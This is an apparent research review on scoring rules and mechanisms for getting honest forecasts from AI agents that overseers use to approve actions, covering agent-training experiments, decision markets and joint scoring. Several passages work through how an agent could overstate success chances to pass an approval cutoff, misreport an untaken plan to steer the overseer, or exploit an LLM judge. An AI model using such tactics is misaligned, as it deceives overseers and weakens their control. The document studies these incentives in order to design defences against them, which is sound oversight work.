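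The same problem affects a second set of experiments, in which Hathidara trained the model on recordings of the untrained agent's attempts. The AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld, another text game, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online store. A baseline that used only the step's position and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After a correction for position and length, the trained agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's were close to 0.5. The trained agent had therefore learned something beyond those two cues, though the WebShop figure is based on only about twenty successes.

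### Which tasks, and which attempts

The ALFWorld agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. The clearest gain came at the first step, after the agent had chosen a command but before the game had responded. The AUROC there rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the control stayed at 0.57. Among attempts at the same task, the first-step forecasts were no better than chance, so the agent was judging the task rather than its own opening move.

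Hathidara chose the main test in advance: whether the agent could tell its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones during the first three steps. None of the four variants significantly improved on the untrained agent. In TextWorld, the same comparison showed a gain, but the format control finished with a slightly higher AUROC than the agent with the forecast reward (0.517 against 0.506), so the forecast reward may not have been the cause.

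An agent that can predict which tasks it will fail can help an overseer decide whether to give it a database migration at all. But an overseer who has to approve or reject a particular migration plan needs to know whether that plan is better or worse than the agent's other ways of doing the job, and there is only weak evidence that agents can predict this.

### Did the choice of scoring rule matter?

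On the WebShop recordings, Hathidara compared six forms of the forecast reward. All six did far better than training without a forecast reward, which scored 0.559. The three proper rules scored 0.882 (spherical), 0.864 (Brier) and 0.828 (logarithmic). An improper rule, 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, scored 0.839. A reward for ranking successes above failures scored 0.845, and a reward for deciding correctly whether to continue scored 0.820. The uncertainty ranges of the six scores overlap.

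Properness still matters, because an improper rule distorts the size of the probabilities. These figures are AUROCs, which ignore that size. The plain-distance rule pushes every report to 100% or 0%, and such reports can still rank most successes above most failures. But an overseer willing to accept a 5% risk and not a 30% risk couldn't use them, because the agent would report a 100% chance of success in both cases.

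The experiments provide less evidence about the weight threshold. The ALFWorld agents, which trained at a weight of 1, succeeded about as often as before, so they had not learned to fail on purpose. However, the control agent's success rate did not rise either, so the training was probably too short or too weak to change how the agents acted. TextWorld is better evidence, since the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2% under the combined reward. Hathidara did not test weights above 1, where the theory predicts trouble, in live training.

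### Predicting the next observation

An agent could also forecast consequences by describing what will happen. In *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses an action and then writes what it expects to observe over the next few steps. *Role-Agent* scores each description from 0 to 1 by how much of its text overlaps with the actual observation.

Text overlap is not a proper scoring rule, because the agent has no way to state a probability. Suppose the migration agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the monitoring system will report "13 services passed, 0 failed" and a 20% chance that it will report "12 services passed, 1 failed". The agent maximizes its expected overlap by writing the more likely report, and the overseer never learns about the 20% chance of a failure. The two reports also share most of their text, so the agent would lose little if its forecast were wrong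 about whether a service failed, which is the only detail that matters here.

Wang and colleagues combine the overlap score $m$ with the task reward by multiplication:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}\,(1+m).$$

The reward multiplies task success by the forecast score so that a failed attempt earns nothing, however well the agent predicted it. An agent therefore gains nothing by deleting a configuration file to make failure certain. But the agent still has a reason to prefer the more predictable of two actions that both sometimes succeed.

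Take two actions that the agent could choose in the same situation, with a task reward of 1 for success and a prediction of one step ahead. A bold action succeeds 80% of the time, but its immediate result is hard to predict and the average overlap is 0.2. A cautious action succeeds 60% of the time, with an average overlap of 0.9. If the overlap does not depend on whether the attempt succeeds, the expected rewards are

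$$0.8\times1.2=0.96\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times1.9=1.14.$$

The cautious action earns more although it fails twice as often. With a one-step prediction, the multiplier lies between 1 and 2, so a perfectly predictable action can earn more than an unpredictable one with barely more than half its success rate. Longer predictions make this worse because they add discounted overlap scores for later steps, and over three steps the multiplier can approach 4. Adding the overlap to the task reward with a weight $w$ below about 0.29 would have correctly ranked the bold action higher, since it would earn $0.8+0.2w$ and the cautious one $0.6+0.9w$. However, failed attempts would then earn some reward for good predictions.

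The calculation covers only part of the training signal. Wang and colleagues use the product to compare actions taken in the same situation, but they also compare whole attempts using the task reward alone, and that comparison favors the bold action. In their tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the prediction reward raised the success rate from 88.0% to 90.9% on ALFWorld and from 68.3% to 71.9% on WebShop. Perhaps useful actions in these environments also tend to be predictable. The benchmarks don't separate usefulness from predictability, so the results don't show what an agent would do when it has to choose between them.

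When the agent had to predict further ahead, up to a fifth of the maximum number of steps, its success rate in ALFWorld fell to 75.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that long predictions crowd out the agent's planning and encourage guesswork and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend).

### Predicting a score and counting the best attempt

*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) adds the task and prediction rewards instead of multiplying them. The agent designs molecules, and a program computes each candidate's properties and combines them into an overall score. Before submitting a candidate, the agent must predict these numbers. The reward for each step is 0.8 times the candidate's score plus 0.2 times a prediction reward, which is 1 minus the prediction error. The prediction reward therefore has a quarter of the task reward's weight, well below the threshold of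 1.

The agent can submit several candidates in one attempt, and only the step with the highest combined reward counts. This rule undermines the incentive to predict honestly, although it makes sense for finding molecules, where a chemist only wants the best candidate. Suppose the agent submits two candidates, and each has an independent 50% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If the prediction error is squared, an honest agent predicts 0.5 for both. It earns 0.95 if at least one candidate succeeds and 0.15 if neither does, for an average of 0.75. If the agent instead predicts 1 for the first candidate and 0.5 for the second, its average rises to 0.775. The higher prediction earns more when the first candidate succeeds, and when it fails, the agent gets the second step's reward instead. An agent trained on this rule for long enough could learn to predict scores that are too high for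 its early candidates.

The results suggest that the reward for prediction contributed little to the improvement. The best molecule that the agent found within 3,000 evaluations scored 4.07 on average when the agent could use tools but made no predictions. Asking for predictions, without any training, raised this to 4.33. Training with the combined reward raised it to 4.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across five runs. Li and colleagues did not train a version that had to make predictions but wasn't rewarded for them, so it is unclear how much of the last 0.06 came from rewarding accuracy.

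An overseer might ask for forecasts without rewarding them so that the agent has no reason to prefer predictable actions. But the agent then has no reason to be accurate either, and asking for forecasts doesn't reliably improve its results. When Li and colleagues asked an older model without tools for predictions, its best molecules became slightly worse.

### Training on recorded actions

Another way to avoid distorting the agent's choices is to train it to predict the results of actions it has already taken. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, describes such a method. The agent first acts in its environment, and the researchers record each situation, action and resulting observation. They then show the agent a recorded situation and action, and reward it for predicting the observation.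 They train it on the task reward only after this stage. Because the action is fixed before the agent predicts its result, the agent cannot get more reward by choosing actions with more predictable results.

In ALFWorld, a prediction scores 1 if it is close enough in meaning to the actual observation and 0 otherwise. An embedding model measures the distance by converting texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts close together. This score isn't proper for probabilities either, since the agent gets the highest expected score by describing whatever is most likely to fall within the allowed distance. In an example from τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, the agent had told a customer how to check a phone's settings. It reasoned that the customer might find the settings correct, find them wrong, or be unable to find them, but it had to predict a single reply, which couldn't express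 that uncertainty.

The agent learned to predict better. The share of its predictions that earned the reward rose from 17% to 76% in ALFWorld and from 19% to 74% in τ²-Bench. The researchers also had people judge the predictions without knowing which model wrote them. By the stricter standard, which required a prediction to contain everything critical to the task, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench.

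Better prediction also led to better performance, even before the agent had received any task reward:

| Training | ALFWorld success | τ²-Bench success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Format reward only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Prediction reward | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction reward, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The format control used the same recordings and the same amount of training, so the gain comes from predicting, not just from seeing more of the environment. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that learning to predict consequences helps an agent act.

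The researchers also tried using a large language model to judge the predictions, but the agent learned to exploit it. When asked what it would see at a countertop, the agent wrote that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents, and the judge gave this full marks. After training on the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, the agent succeeded in 14.5% of ALFWorld tasks, hardly better than with no training. An overseer would make the same mistake by accepting a forecast such as "the migration will have the expected effects".

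### Forecasting events that the agent doesn't control

Other researchers have trained agents with the Brier reward to forecast world events. These agents can search for information but can't make the events more predictable, so their reward can consist entirely of the forecast score. That would be dangerous for an agent that also chose the action, because it could raise its score by choosing actions with predictable outcomes.

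In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on questions about the following day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Each day the agent searched the web and stated probabilities for 500 questions, and the next evening the system looked up the answers and updated the model. (The system discarded about 36% of the questions because their answers weren't available in time.) Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. Some of this improvement could again come from learning base rates, since a narrow temperature range is usually wrong. But the models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't trained on and where a lower average forecast would not help.

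Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent forecast most events on several dates, and on each date it could search only the news published by then. On 230 later events, the share of forecasts in which the agent's favored outcome occurred rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The average Brier penalty, which here sums the squared gaps over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would have given a penalty of 0.771. The trained agent still did much worse than the crowd. Its average logarithmic score was 0.40 lower, so it typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

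To find out what the agent had learned, Ye and colleagues had several models make forecasts from the articles that the trained and untrained agents had collected. Using the trained agent's articles reduced the penalty by 0.011 to 0.016 for every model. Having the trained agent, rather than the untrained one, read the articles and make the forecasts reduced it by about 0.06. So training made the agent slightly better at finding evidence and considerably better at turning it into probabilities.

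They also found that a common step in GRPO can make a proper scoring rule improper. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that in large groups this division has the same effect as replacing the agent's belief $q_k$ in each outcome $k$ with a probability proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is how much the reward varies across the agent's reports when $k$ occurs.

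For example, suppose an agent believes that an event has an 80% chance, and its reports cluster around 80%. Under the Brier reward, a small change in the report matters four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it does if the event happens. The division cancels this difference, so the cases where the event happens gain four times as much relative influence. The report that training favors becomes

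$$\frac{4\times0.8}{4\times0.8+0.2}\approx0.94.$$

As the reports move toward 94%, the imbalance grows and the target moves closer to certainty. In the experiments, as predicted, the division made the agent's forecasts too extreme and worsened its Brier and logarithmic scores, but hardly changed its accuracy in picking the most likely outcome. Leaving out the division fixed the problem. Hathidara's live training also subtracts the average without dividing, so it avoids this distortion.

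Questions about world events do not test whether the same agents would forecast the effects of their own actions as accurately when they have a stake in what the forecast's reader decides.

### Accuracy when approval is at stake

Together, these experiments show that training can improve an agent's predictions about its own future, and that learning to predict can make it better at its task. They don't test whether an agent will forecast honestly when doing so would lead an overseer to withhold approval, because no overseer used the forecasts to approve or block anything.

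Hathidara estimated how useful the forecasts would be for this purpose. Among the 10% of early steps at which the agent was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and between 56% and 66% did after it. But Hathidara calculated these shares after the attempts were over. During training, the agent could carry on whatever confidence it reported, so it gained nothing by sounding confident.

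If the overseer had blocked every action with a forecast below 70%, the agent would have had a reason to overstate its chance of success. An agent that believes it has a 60% chance loses only 0.01 in expected Brier reward by reporting 70%, and it gains a 60% chance of earning the task reward. An experiment could test for this by enforcing such a cutoff during training and checking whether forecasts bunch just above it. The researchers would first have to decide how to reward forecasts below the cutoff, since the overseer would block those actions and there would be no outcome to score. The agent could also benefit from hiding side effects, but none of these experiments asked for the probability of one.

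## Forecasts for actions that were not taken

An overseer who asks for forecasts before approving anything will often want to use them to choose between actions. The agent then gives a conditional forecast, which contains a separate forecast for each available action. The overseer sees only the outcome of the action taken. Boeken and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast can be right about the actions the overseer might choose after seeing it and wrong about the rest, and the forecast itself affects which actions those are.

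Suppose the agent has two plans for migrating the database. It believes that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B a 25% chance. The overseer carries out whichever plan has the higher forecast and scores the agent with the Brier reward for that forecast. If the agent is honest, the overseer chooses plan A and the agent expects a reward of $1-0.25=0.75$. If the agent instead gives plan A a 20% chance, the overseer chooses plan B and the agent expects $1-0.1875=0.8125$. Lying raises the agent's expected reward and leads the overseer to carry out a plan that is half as likely to work.

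These numbers come from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 analysis of the problem. The lie is about plan A, which the overseer never carries out, so no outcome can contradict it. Checking the agent's calibration wouldn't expose the lie either, because plans with a 25% forecast would have succeeded 25% of the time.

### The limits of a deterministic choice

A decision rule determines which action the overseer takes given the forecasts, or the probability of each action. It is deterministic if the same forecasts always lead to the same action. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the overseer uses a deterministic decision rule.

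Suppose two agents both give plan A a 50% chance of success, but one gives plan B a 25% chance and the other gives it 10%. The overseer chooses plan A after either honest report. Because the agents agree about plan A, they expect the same score as each other from the 25% report, and likewise from the 10% report. A strictly proper rule would have to give each agent a higher expected score for its own report than for the other's, which is impossible.

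A scoring rule can still have a weaker property, called quasi-strict properness. A rule has this property if honesty is among the agent's best options and every best report is truthful about the actions that the overseer might take after reading it. Chen and Kash (2011) adopted this definition in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* after noticing that Othman and Sandholm's version failed when two actions were tied.

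For an overseer who always takes the action with the higher forecast, Othman and Sandholm found a quasi-strictly proper rule. The reward is $2c-c^2$ for a success and $-c^2$ for a failure, where $c$ is the forecast for the action taken. If the agent forecasts that action honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the action's probability of success. This is 0.25 if the overseer chooses plan A and 0.0625 if the agent diverts the choice to plan B. The formula equals a task reward of 1 for success plus the Brier reward at weight 1, minus 1. So the combined reward that stops an agent from choosing hopeless actions when the choice is its own also stops it from steering the overseer toward them.

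However, the agent can still give plan B any probability below 50%. It earns the same reward for 49% as for 0%, so the overseer can't tell whether plan B would be a reasonable fallback.

### Chen and Kash's theorem

Chen and Kash described every proper scoring rule for every decision rule, including rules that choose at random. Write the conditional forecast as a table $P$, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. Let $D_i(P)$ be the probability that the overseer takes action $i$ after reading $P$. If the overseer takes action $i$ and outcome $o$ follows, a proper rule pays

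$$S_{i,o}(P)=G(P)-G'(P):P+\frac{G'_{i,o}(P)}{D_i(P)}.$$

Here $G$ is a convex function of the whole table, and $G(P)$ is the reward that an honest agent with beliefs $P$ expects. $G'(P)$ is a table of how fast $G$ changes with each entry of $P$. The colon means multiplying the matching entries of two tables and adding the results. Only the last term depends on the action taken and its outcome. Dividing by $D_i(P)$ makes up for how rarely the overseer takes that action.

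When the agent calculates its expected reward, it multiplies each action's score by the probability of that action, and this cancels the division. An agent that believes $Q$ and reports $P$ therefore expects

$$G(P)+G'(P):(Q-P).$$

This is the height at $Q$ of a flat surface that touches $G$ at $P$. The surface works like the touching line for a single forecast, so the agent cannot do better than reporting $Q$.

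The theorem adds one condition that has no counterpart for rain forecasts. If the overseer will never take action $i$ after reading $P$, all the slopes in row $i$ must be zero, so the expected reward can't depend on the agent's forecast for an action that the overseer is certain to reject. A strictly convex function generally can't be that flat, which is why deterministic choices rule out strict properness. If every action always has some chance of being taken, the condition never applies, and any strictly convex function gives a strictly proper rule. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, later proved a more general theorem that covers this result, the classical one for single forecasts, and much of the theory of auctions.

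### Randomizing over every action

The theorem suggests a remedy in which the overseer gives every action some chance of being chosen, draws one at random, and divides the Brier reward by the probability of drawing that action. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. The table shows the calculation for the two migration plans, assuming the overseer takes the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

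| Report for A and B | Contribution of plan A | Contribution of plan B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50%, 25% | 0.9 × (0.75 / 0.9) = 0.75 | 0.1 × (0.8125 / 0.1) = 0.8125 | 1.5625 |
| Lie: 20%, 25% | 0.1 × (0.66 / 0.1) = 0.66 | 0.9 × (0.8125 / 0.9) = 0.8125 | 1.4725 |

The lie still diverts the choice to plan B, but the agent no longer gains from that. The probabilities cancel, so the totals would be the same if the overseer used 99% and 1%. The agent expects to earn what it would if the overseer could carry out both plans and score both forecasts.

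Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant will skip. They have reason to work equally hard on every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded. Chen and colleagues also show that the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. It only has to trust that every action has some chance of being taken and that the overseer will divide the score by the probability of the action taken.

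### Decision markets

Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations could use betting markets to make decisions. A decision market contains a separate prediction market for each action. *Futarchy* is the use of such markets for collective decisions. Once the organization has decided, the market for the chosen action pays out according to what happens, and the organizer cancels the others. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that they are canceled because, if nobody adopts a policy, the event that traders were betting on can never occur.

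Canceling the other markets gives traders the same opportunity that the migration agent had. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will build either a solar or a wind project, whichever is more likely to be profitable. The market forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. Each trader earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company builds wind, cancels the solar market, and pays her nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, which she thinks is the worse project, and she earns an average of 1/9 on the Brier scale for her correction.

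A quasi-strictly proper rule doesn't solve this problem, because a trader's pay also depends on the previous trader's forecast. In another of Othman and Sandholm's examples, the market gives two actions 80% and 30% chances of success, and a trader believes the second action's chance is 75%. She earns nothing by reporting 75%, because the organization will still take the first action. She can profit by claiming 81%, which makes the organization take the second action instead. Nobody who shares her beliefs can then gain by correcting the price.

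Choosing actions at random doesn't ensure honest forecasts unless the scores are also weighted correctly. Chen and Kash considered a market in which an organization chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success, and traders are scored with a rule that is strictly proper for a single forecaster. If the market's forecasts are correct at 80% and 70%, the next trader does best by changing both to 75%, so the organization can no longer tell which action is better. Inverse probability weighting prevents this because each trader's expected score no longer depends on how likely the organization is to take each action.

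In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) worked out how to do the same with ordinary contracts. If the organization takes an action with probability 10%, a winning contract on that action pays $10 instead of $1. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), they used weighted scores to train simulated agents that each held part of the relevant information. The agents learned to solve a simple problem in which they repeatedly chose between options after seeing clues about which was better.

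### The price of randomizing

An overseer that randomizes must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. For the two migration plans, the loss can be small. Choosing plan B 1% of the time lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to 49.75%. But if one option would destroy the customer records, a 1% chance of taking it at each decision means a 63% chance of destroying them at least once in a hundred decisions.

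Chen and colleagues note that the overseer's promise to randomize may not be credible. A person who has just read that an action will probably destroy the records is unlikely to choose at random whether to allow it. If the agent expects the overseer to back out, it has no reason to forecast that action's consequences accurately. An automated overseer could keep the promise more reliably, but that could mean allowing a dangerous action.

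The scores also become very noisy. If the overseer takes an action 1% of the time, it must multiply that action's score by 100. The lie about plan A lowers the agent's score by an average of 0.09 per decision. If the overseer always carried out plan A, the honest report's advantage would reach two standard errors after about 45 decisions. If it carried out plan A 1% of the time, this would take about 4,800 decisions. The overseer can remove some of the noise by dividing only the squared gap by the probability and awarding the 1 in the Brier reward separately. This leaves the penalty for lying unchanged and gives an agent that makes accurate forecasts a steadier reward.

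Under Chen and Kash's construction, the overseer can also rule out some actions in advance and randomize over the rest. The agent then has a strict incentive to forecast honestly for every remaining action. But the overseer has to know which actions to exclude without relying on the agent's forecasts. If the overseer excludes any action the agent forecasts will be disastrous, the agent can get any action excluded by predicting disaster, and that forecast can't be checked because the action is never taken.

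A related theorem suggests that some loss in decision quality is unavoidable. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) shows that an overseer can find out which of two competing decision makers is better only by accepting worse decisions along the way.

### Approval as a decision rule

An overseer who approves or blocks a single proposal is also choosing between actions. Suppose the overseer approves a migration if the agent forecasts at least a 70% chance of success. If the overseer approves it, the agent receives the Brier reward, plus a task reward of 1 if the migration succeeds. If the overseer blocks it, there is no outcome to score and the agent receives nothing.

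An agent that believes the migration has a 60% chance of success loses only 0.01 in expected Brier reward by claiming 70%, and the claim gets the migration approved. The agent then expects $0.6+0.75=1.35$ in total, so it does better by lying than by reporting 60%, which would earn zero. Under these rewards, any agent with a true chance $p$ below 70% expects $0.51+1.4p$ from claiming exactly 70%, so even an agent that is sure to fail would make the claim and receive 0.51.

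This lie does leave evidence, because the overseer carries out the migration and sees the result. Many forecasts would be exactly 70%, and fewer than 70% of those migrations would succeed. The overseer could raise the cutoff, but the agent could then raise its forecasts to match.

Part of the problem is that the agent receives nothing for a blocked proposal. When every forecast gets a score, adding a constant to the scoring rule makes no difference to the agent. Here it does, because the agent receives the constant only if the overseer approves. The overseer can therefore give the agent a fixed amount for each blocked proposal, equal to what an honest agent would expect from approval exactly at the cutoff. In the example this is $0.7+0.79=1.49$. An agent that puts the probability at 60% then expects 1.35 from lying and receives 1.49 for being honest. An agent that puts it at 80% expects 1.64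 from an honest forecast, so it still prefers approval.

The fixed reward applies Chen and Kash's quasi-strictly proper rules by treating blocking as an action whose result everyone knows. It has the usual weakness of such rules, which is that an agent that expects to be blocked has no reason to distinguish a 60% chance from a 10% chance. The agent also receives 1.49 for a hopeless proposal and only 1.64 on average for a plan with an 80% chance of success. If good plans take much more effort, an agent might learn to submit hopeless ones.

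Alternatively, the overseer could approve one in twenty of the proposals below the cutoff and multiply both the task reward and the Brier reward for those by 20. If it multiplied only the Brier reward, an agent that believes its proposal has a 60% chance of success could still raise its chance of approval from 5% to 100% by claiming 70%. This would add $0.95\times0.6=0.57$ to its expected task reward and reduce its expected Brier reward by only 0.01.

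### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

The fixed payment works only if the overseer knows everything that the agent gains from approval. Boutilier studied the general problem of a forecaster who cares which decision follows. In his example, a mayor moves a ceremony to a banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough, and the forecaster gains from the move because a relative owns the hall. Boutilier's solution is to pay a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the move is worth 0.05 to the forecaster, the mayor pays 0.05 less whenever the ceremony moves, so the forecaster's total gain equals the proper score.

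Boutilier proved that every payment formula that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster has this form. The mayor can keep the threshold secret and promise to deduct the right amount for whichever decision follows. Secrecy alone would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it, because the forecaster could still guess roughly where the threshold is.

The mayor may not know exactly what the move is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows the value of each decision to within a range of width $\delta$, the forecaster can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying, or $\delta$ if the mayor always picks the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Under the Brier reward, a lie lowers the forecaster's expected reward by the square of its size. A range of 0.01 therefore limits lies to about 14 percentage points, or 10 if the mayor uses midpoints, which still lets the forecaster report 70%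 when it believes 60%.

Since a lie harms the overseer only if it changes the decision, Boutilier suggests a scoring rule that is especially strict near the threshold. The overseer could make the curve $G$ ten times as strongly curved around 70%, which would raise the penalty for reporting 70% instead of 60% to 0.1, up from 0.01. This would deter an agent with a small leftover stake, but not one that stands to gain a whole task reward.

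Boutilier assumes that the mayor finds out whether it rains no matter where the ceremony is held. An overseer who blocks a migration doesn't see what it would have done, so deducting the agent's stake removes one motive for lying but still leaves no outcome to score the forecast against. The size of the stake may also be hard to know. The overseer knows the reward it set for the task, but an agent trained on many jobs might have come to favor finishing them for reasons that the current reward doesn't capture.

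### Substitutes for the missing outcome

An overseer that has a resettable copy of the system can try every plan there. Each forecast then has an outcome, including those for plans the overseer rejects. For the two migration plans, the agent would expect a total of 1.5625 if it is honest and 1.4725 if it lies, the same as with randomizing, but without risky draws or multiplied scores.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent used copies of its environment to choose its actions. At each step in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, the agent proposed four actions, and the researchers tried each distinct one for a single step in a copy. A second network, called a critic, estimated the chance of eventual success from each resulting situation, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. This raised the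 success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% when the agent took the action it had proposed most often.

The critic's estimates would be a poor replacement for actual outcomes in scoring. To test them, Gao and colleagues continued the task three times after each action in many pairs. Among the 195 pairs whose actions had different success rates, the critic picked the better action only 57% of the time. It did much better when the difference was large, correctly ranking 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success all three times and the other never did. An overseer would do better to run each plan to the end in the copy.

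When no copy is available, a learned world model can predict what would have happened. Gao and colleagues trained one on recorded actions and their results, and choosing actions by its predictions gave a success rate of 66.4%, close to the result with real copies. The model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed objects new to the agent.

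A world model could therefore be good enough for choosing actions but unsuitable for scoring forecasts. The dangers of a migration often come from things nobody has looked at, such as a forgotten billing job. If the agent has found the job but the world model has no record of it, an honest warning would score badly against the model's prediction. The agent would learn to predict the model's output instead of the real outcome. Gao and colleagues handled a similar weakness in the critic by running a few real alternatives during training and trusting the critic's comparisons only as far as those results justified. An overseer could likewise test some of the rejected plans to see how often the world model was right about them.

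Another approach is to score the agent against evidence that exists whatever the overseer decides. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suppose that the overseer has a noisy private signal about whether an action would succeed. The agent forecasts the signal, and the overseer scores the forecast against it. Since the score doesn't depend on which action the overseer takes, the overseer can always take the best one.

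In the simulations, the signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An agent that believes an action has a chance $p$ of success should give a positive signal a probability of $(1+p)/3$, which is 50% for plan A and about 42% for plan B. The overseer can work backward from these figures to the agent's beliefs. To make plan A appear to have a 20% chance of success, the agent would have to forecast 40% for its signal, which would lower its expected Brier reward by 0.01. If the outcome itself were scored, the same lie would lower the expected reward by 0.09, so the noise in the signal makes the incentive for honesty one-ninth as strong. The simulated agents nevertheless learned to do about as well as an ideal statistician with access to everyone's information.

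The method works only if the signal responds to whatever would make the action fail. For a migration, the signal might be a reviewer's verdict that the overseer hides from the agent. If the reviewer can't notice the billing job, the verdict will be the same whether or not the job exists, and the agent would lose reward by taking the job into account. The method then doesn't reward the agent for using the knowledge that the overseer most needs from it.

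An overseer without a signal of its own could get one from other agents. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one agent a share of the profits in return for its signal, or asking two agents for their signals and rewarding them for agreeing, with a correction for agents that always give the same answer. In both cases, the agents must not collude, and their signals must be related only through the outcome. Two copies of the same language model would probably share many mistakes and be rewarded for agreeing on them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) examines markets that pay traders without ever observing an outcome, and concludes that they give traders an incentive to report truthfully only if all the traders start from the same prior beliefs.

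## Scoring two forecasters against each other

A single agent that forecasts the outcomes of several plans can gain by lying to steer the overseer away from the best one, because the forecast for a rejected plan is never tested. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) proposed adding a second forecaster.

Both agents forecast the results of every action, and each receives its own score minus the other's. With $n$ agents, each receives its own score minus the average of the others':

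$$S_i = s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j.$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s score, under an ordinary strictly proper rule, for its forecast of the action that the overseer took. The rewards always sum to zero. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposed subtracting the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's score, to reward the better of several forecasters of one event. Hudson later showed that this can also remove the incentive to steer a decision.

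### Why steering stops paying

This example uses the two migration plans again, with a 50% chance of success for plan A and 25% for plan B. Two agents know both figures, and the overseer runs whichever plan has the higher forecast. If the agents disagree about a plan, the overseer uses the higher of their two forecasts for it. The table shows each agent's expected Brier reward. Forecasts not shown in the table are honest.

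| Reports | Plan taken | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 says 20% for A | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both say 20% for A | B | 0 | 0 |
| Both say 60% for B | B | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 says 60% for B | B | 0.1225 | −0.1225 |

When both agents are honest, each scores 0.75 for plan A, so the difference between their scores is zero. Diverting the overseer to plan B would raise both scores to 0.8125, and the difference would still be zero. An agent forecasting alone would have gained 0.0625 from the diversion.

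The agents could also give the same false forecast without losing any reward, but either one could then gain by forecasting honestly. If both say 20% for plan A, an agent that switches to 50% gets plan A chosen and takes 0.09 from its rival. If both say 60% for plan B, an agent that switches to 25% doesn't change the decision, because its rival still says 60%, and it gains 0.1225. The overseer can therefore run plan A every time, without randomizing and without building its preferences into the reward.

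### The theorem and its decision rules

Hudson's main theorem assumes a finite list of actions and outcomes, an overseer who can consistently rank all the possible forecasts, and at least two agents who all know the true probabilities. A set of reports is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own report. Under the decision rule in the example, which Hudson called optimistic-max in the 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the overseer takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and all the agents forecast that action's outcomes accurately.

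The proof uses the fact that every agent's expected score in equilibrium is exactly zero. With two agents, this is because either can guarantee zero by copying the other's forecasts, and they can't both expect more. So a set of reports can't be an equilibrium if some agent could expect a score above zero by changing its own report. Hudson shows that some agent always can when the reports lead the overseer to the wrong action.

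An overseer might want to consider the less favorable forecast for each action too, particularly if it contains a warning. Under the mean-max rule, the overseer averages the forecasts for each action and takes the action with the best average. Hudson proves the same result for this rule with two agents, provided the overseer's preferences meet a standard condition, as they do if the overseer maximizes expected utility.

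With three agents, averaging can fail. Say plan A has a 90% chance of success and plan B 80%, but all three agents report 10% for plan A and 80% for plan B. Even if one agent switches to the most extreme forecasts, 100% for plan A and 0% for plan B, the averages only move to 40% and 53%. The overseer still runs plan B, so no single agent can profit by exposing the lie. Two agents could profit by exposing it together, and the preprint proves that mean-max works for any number of agents if they can form such coalitions. It also works if the overseer occasionally leaves a randomly chosen agent out of the average.

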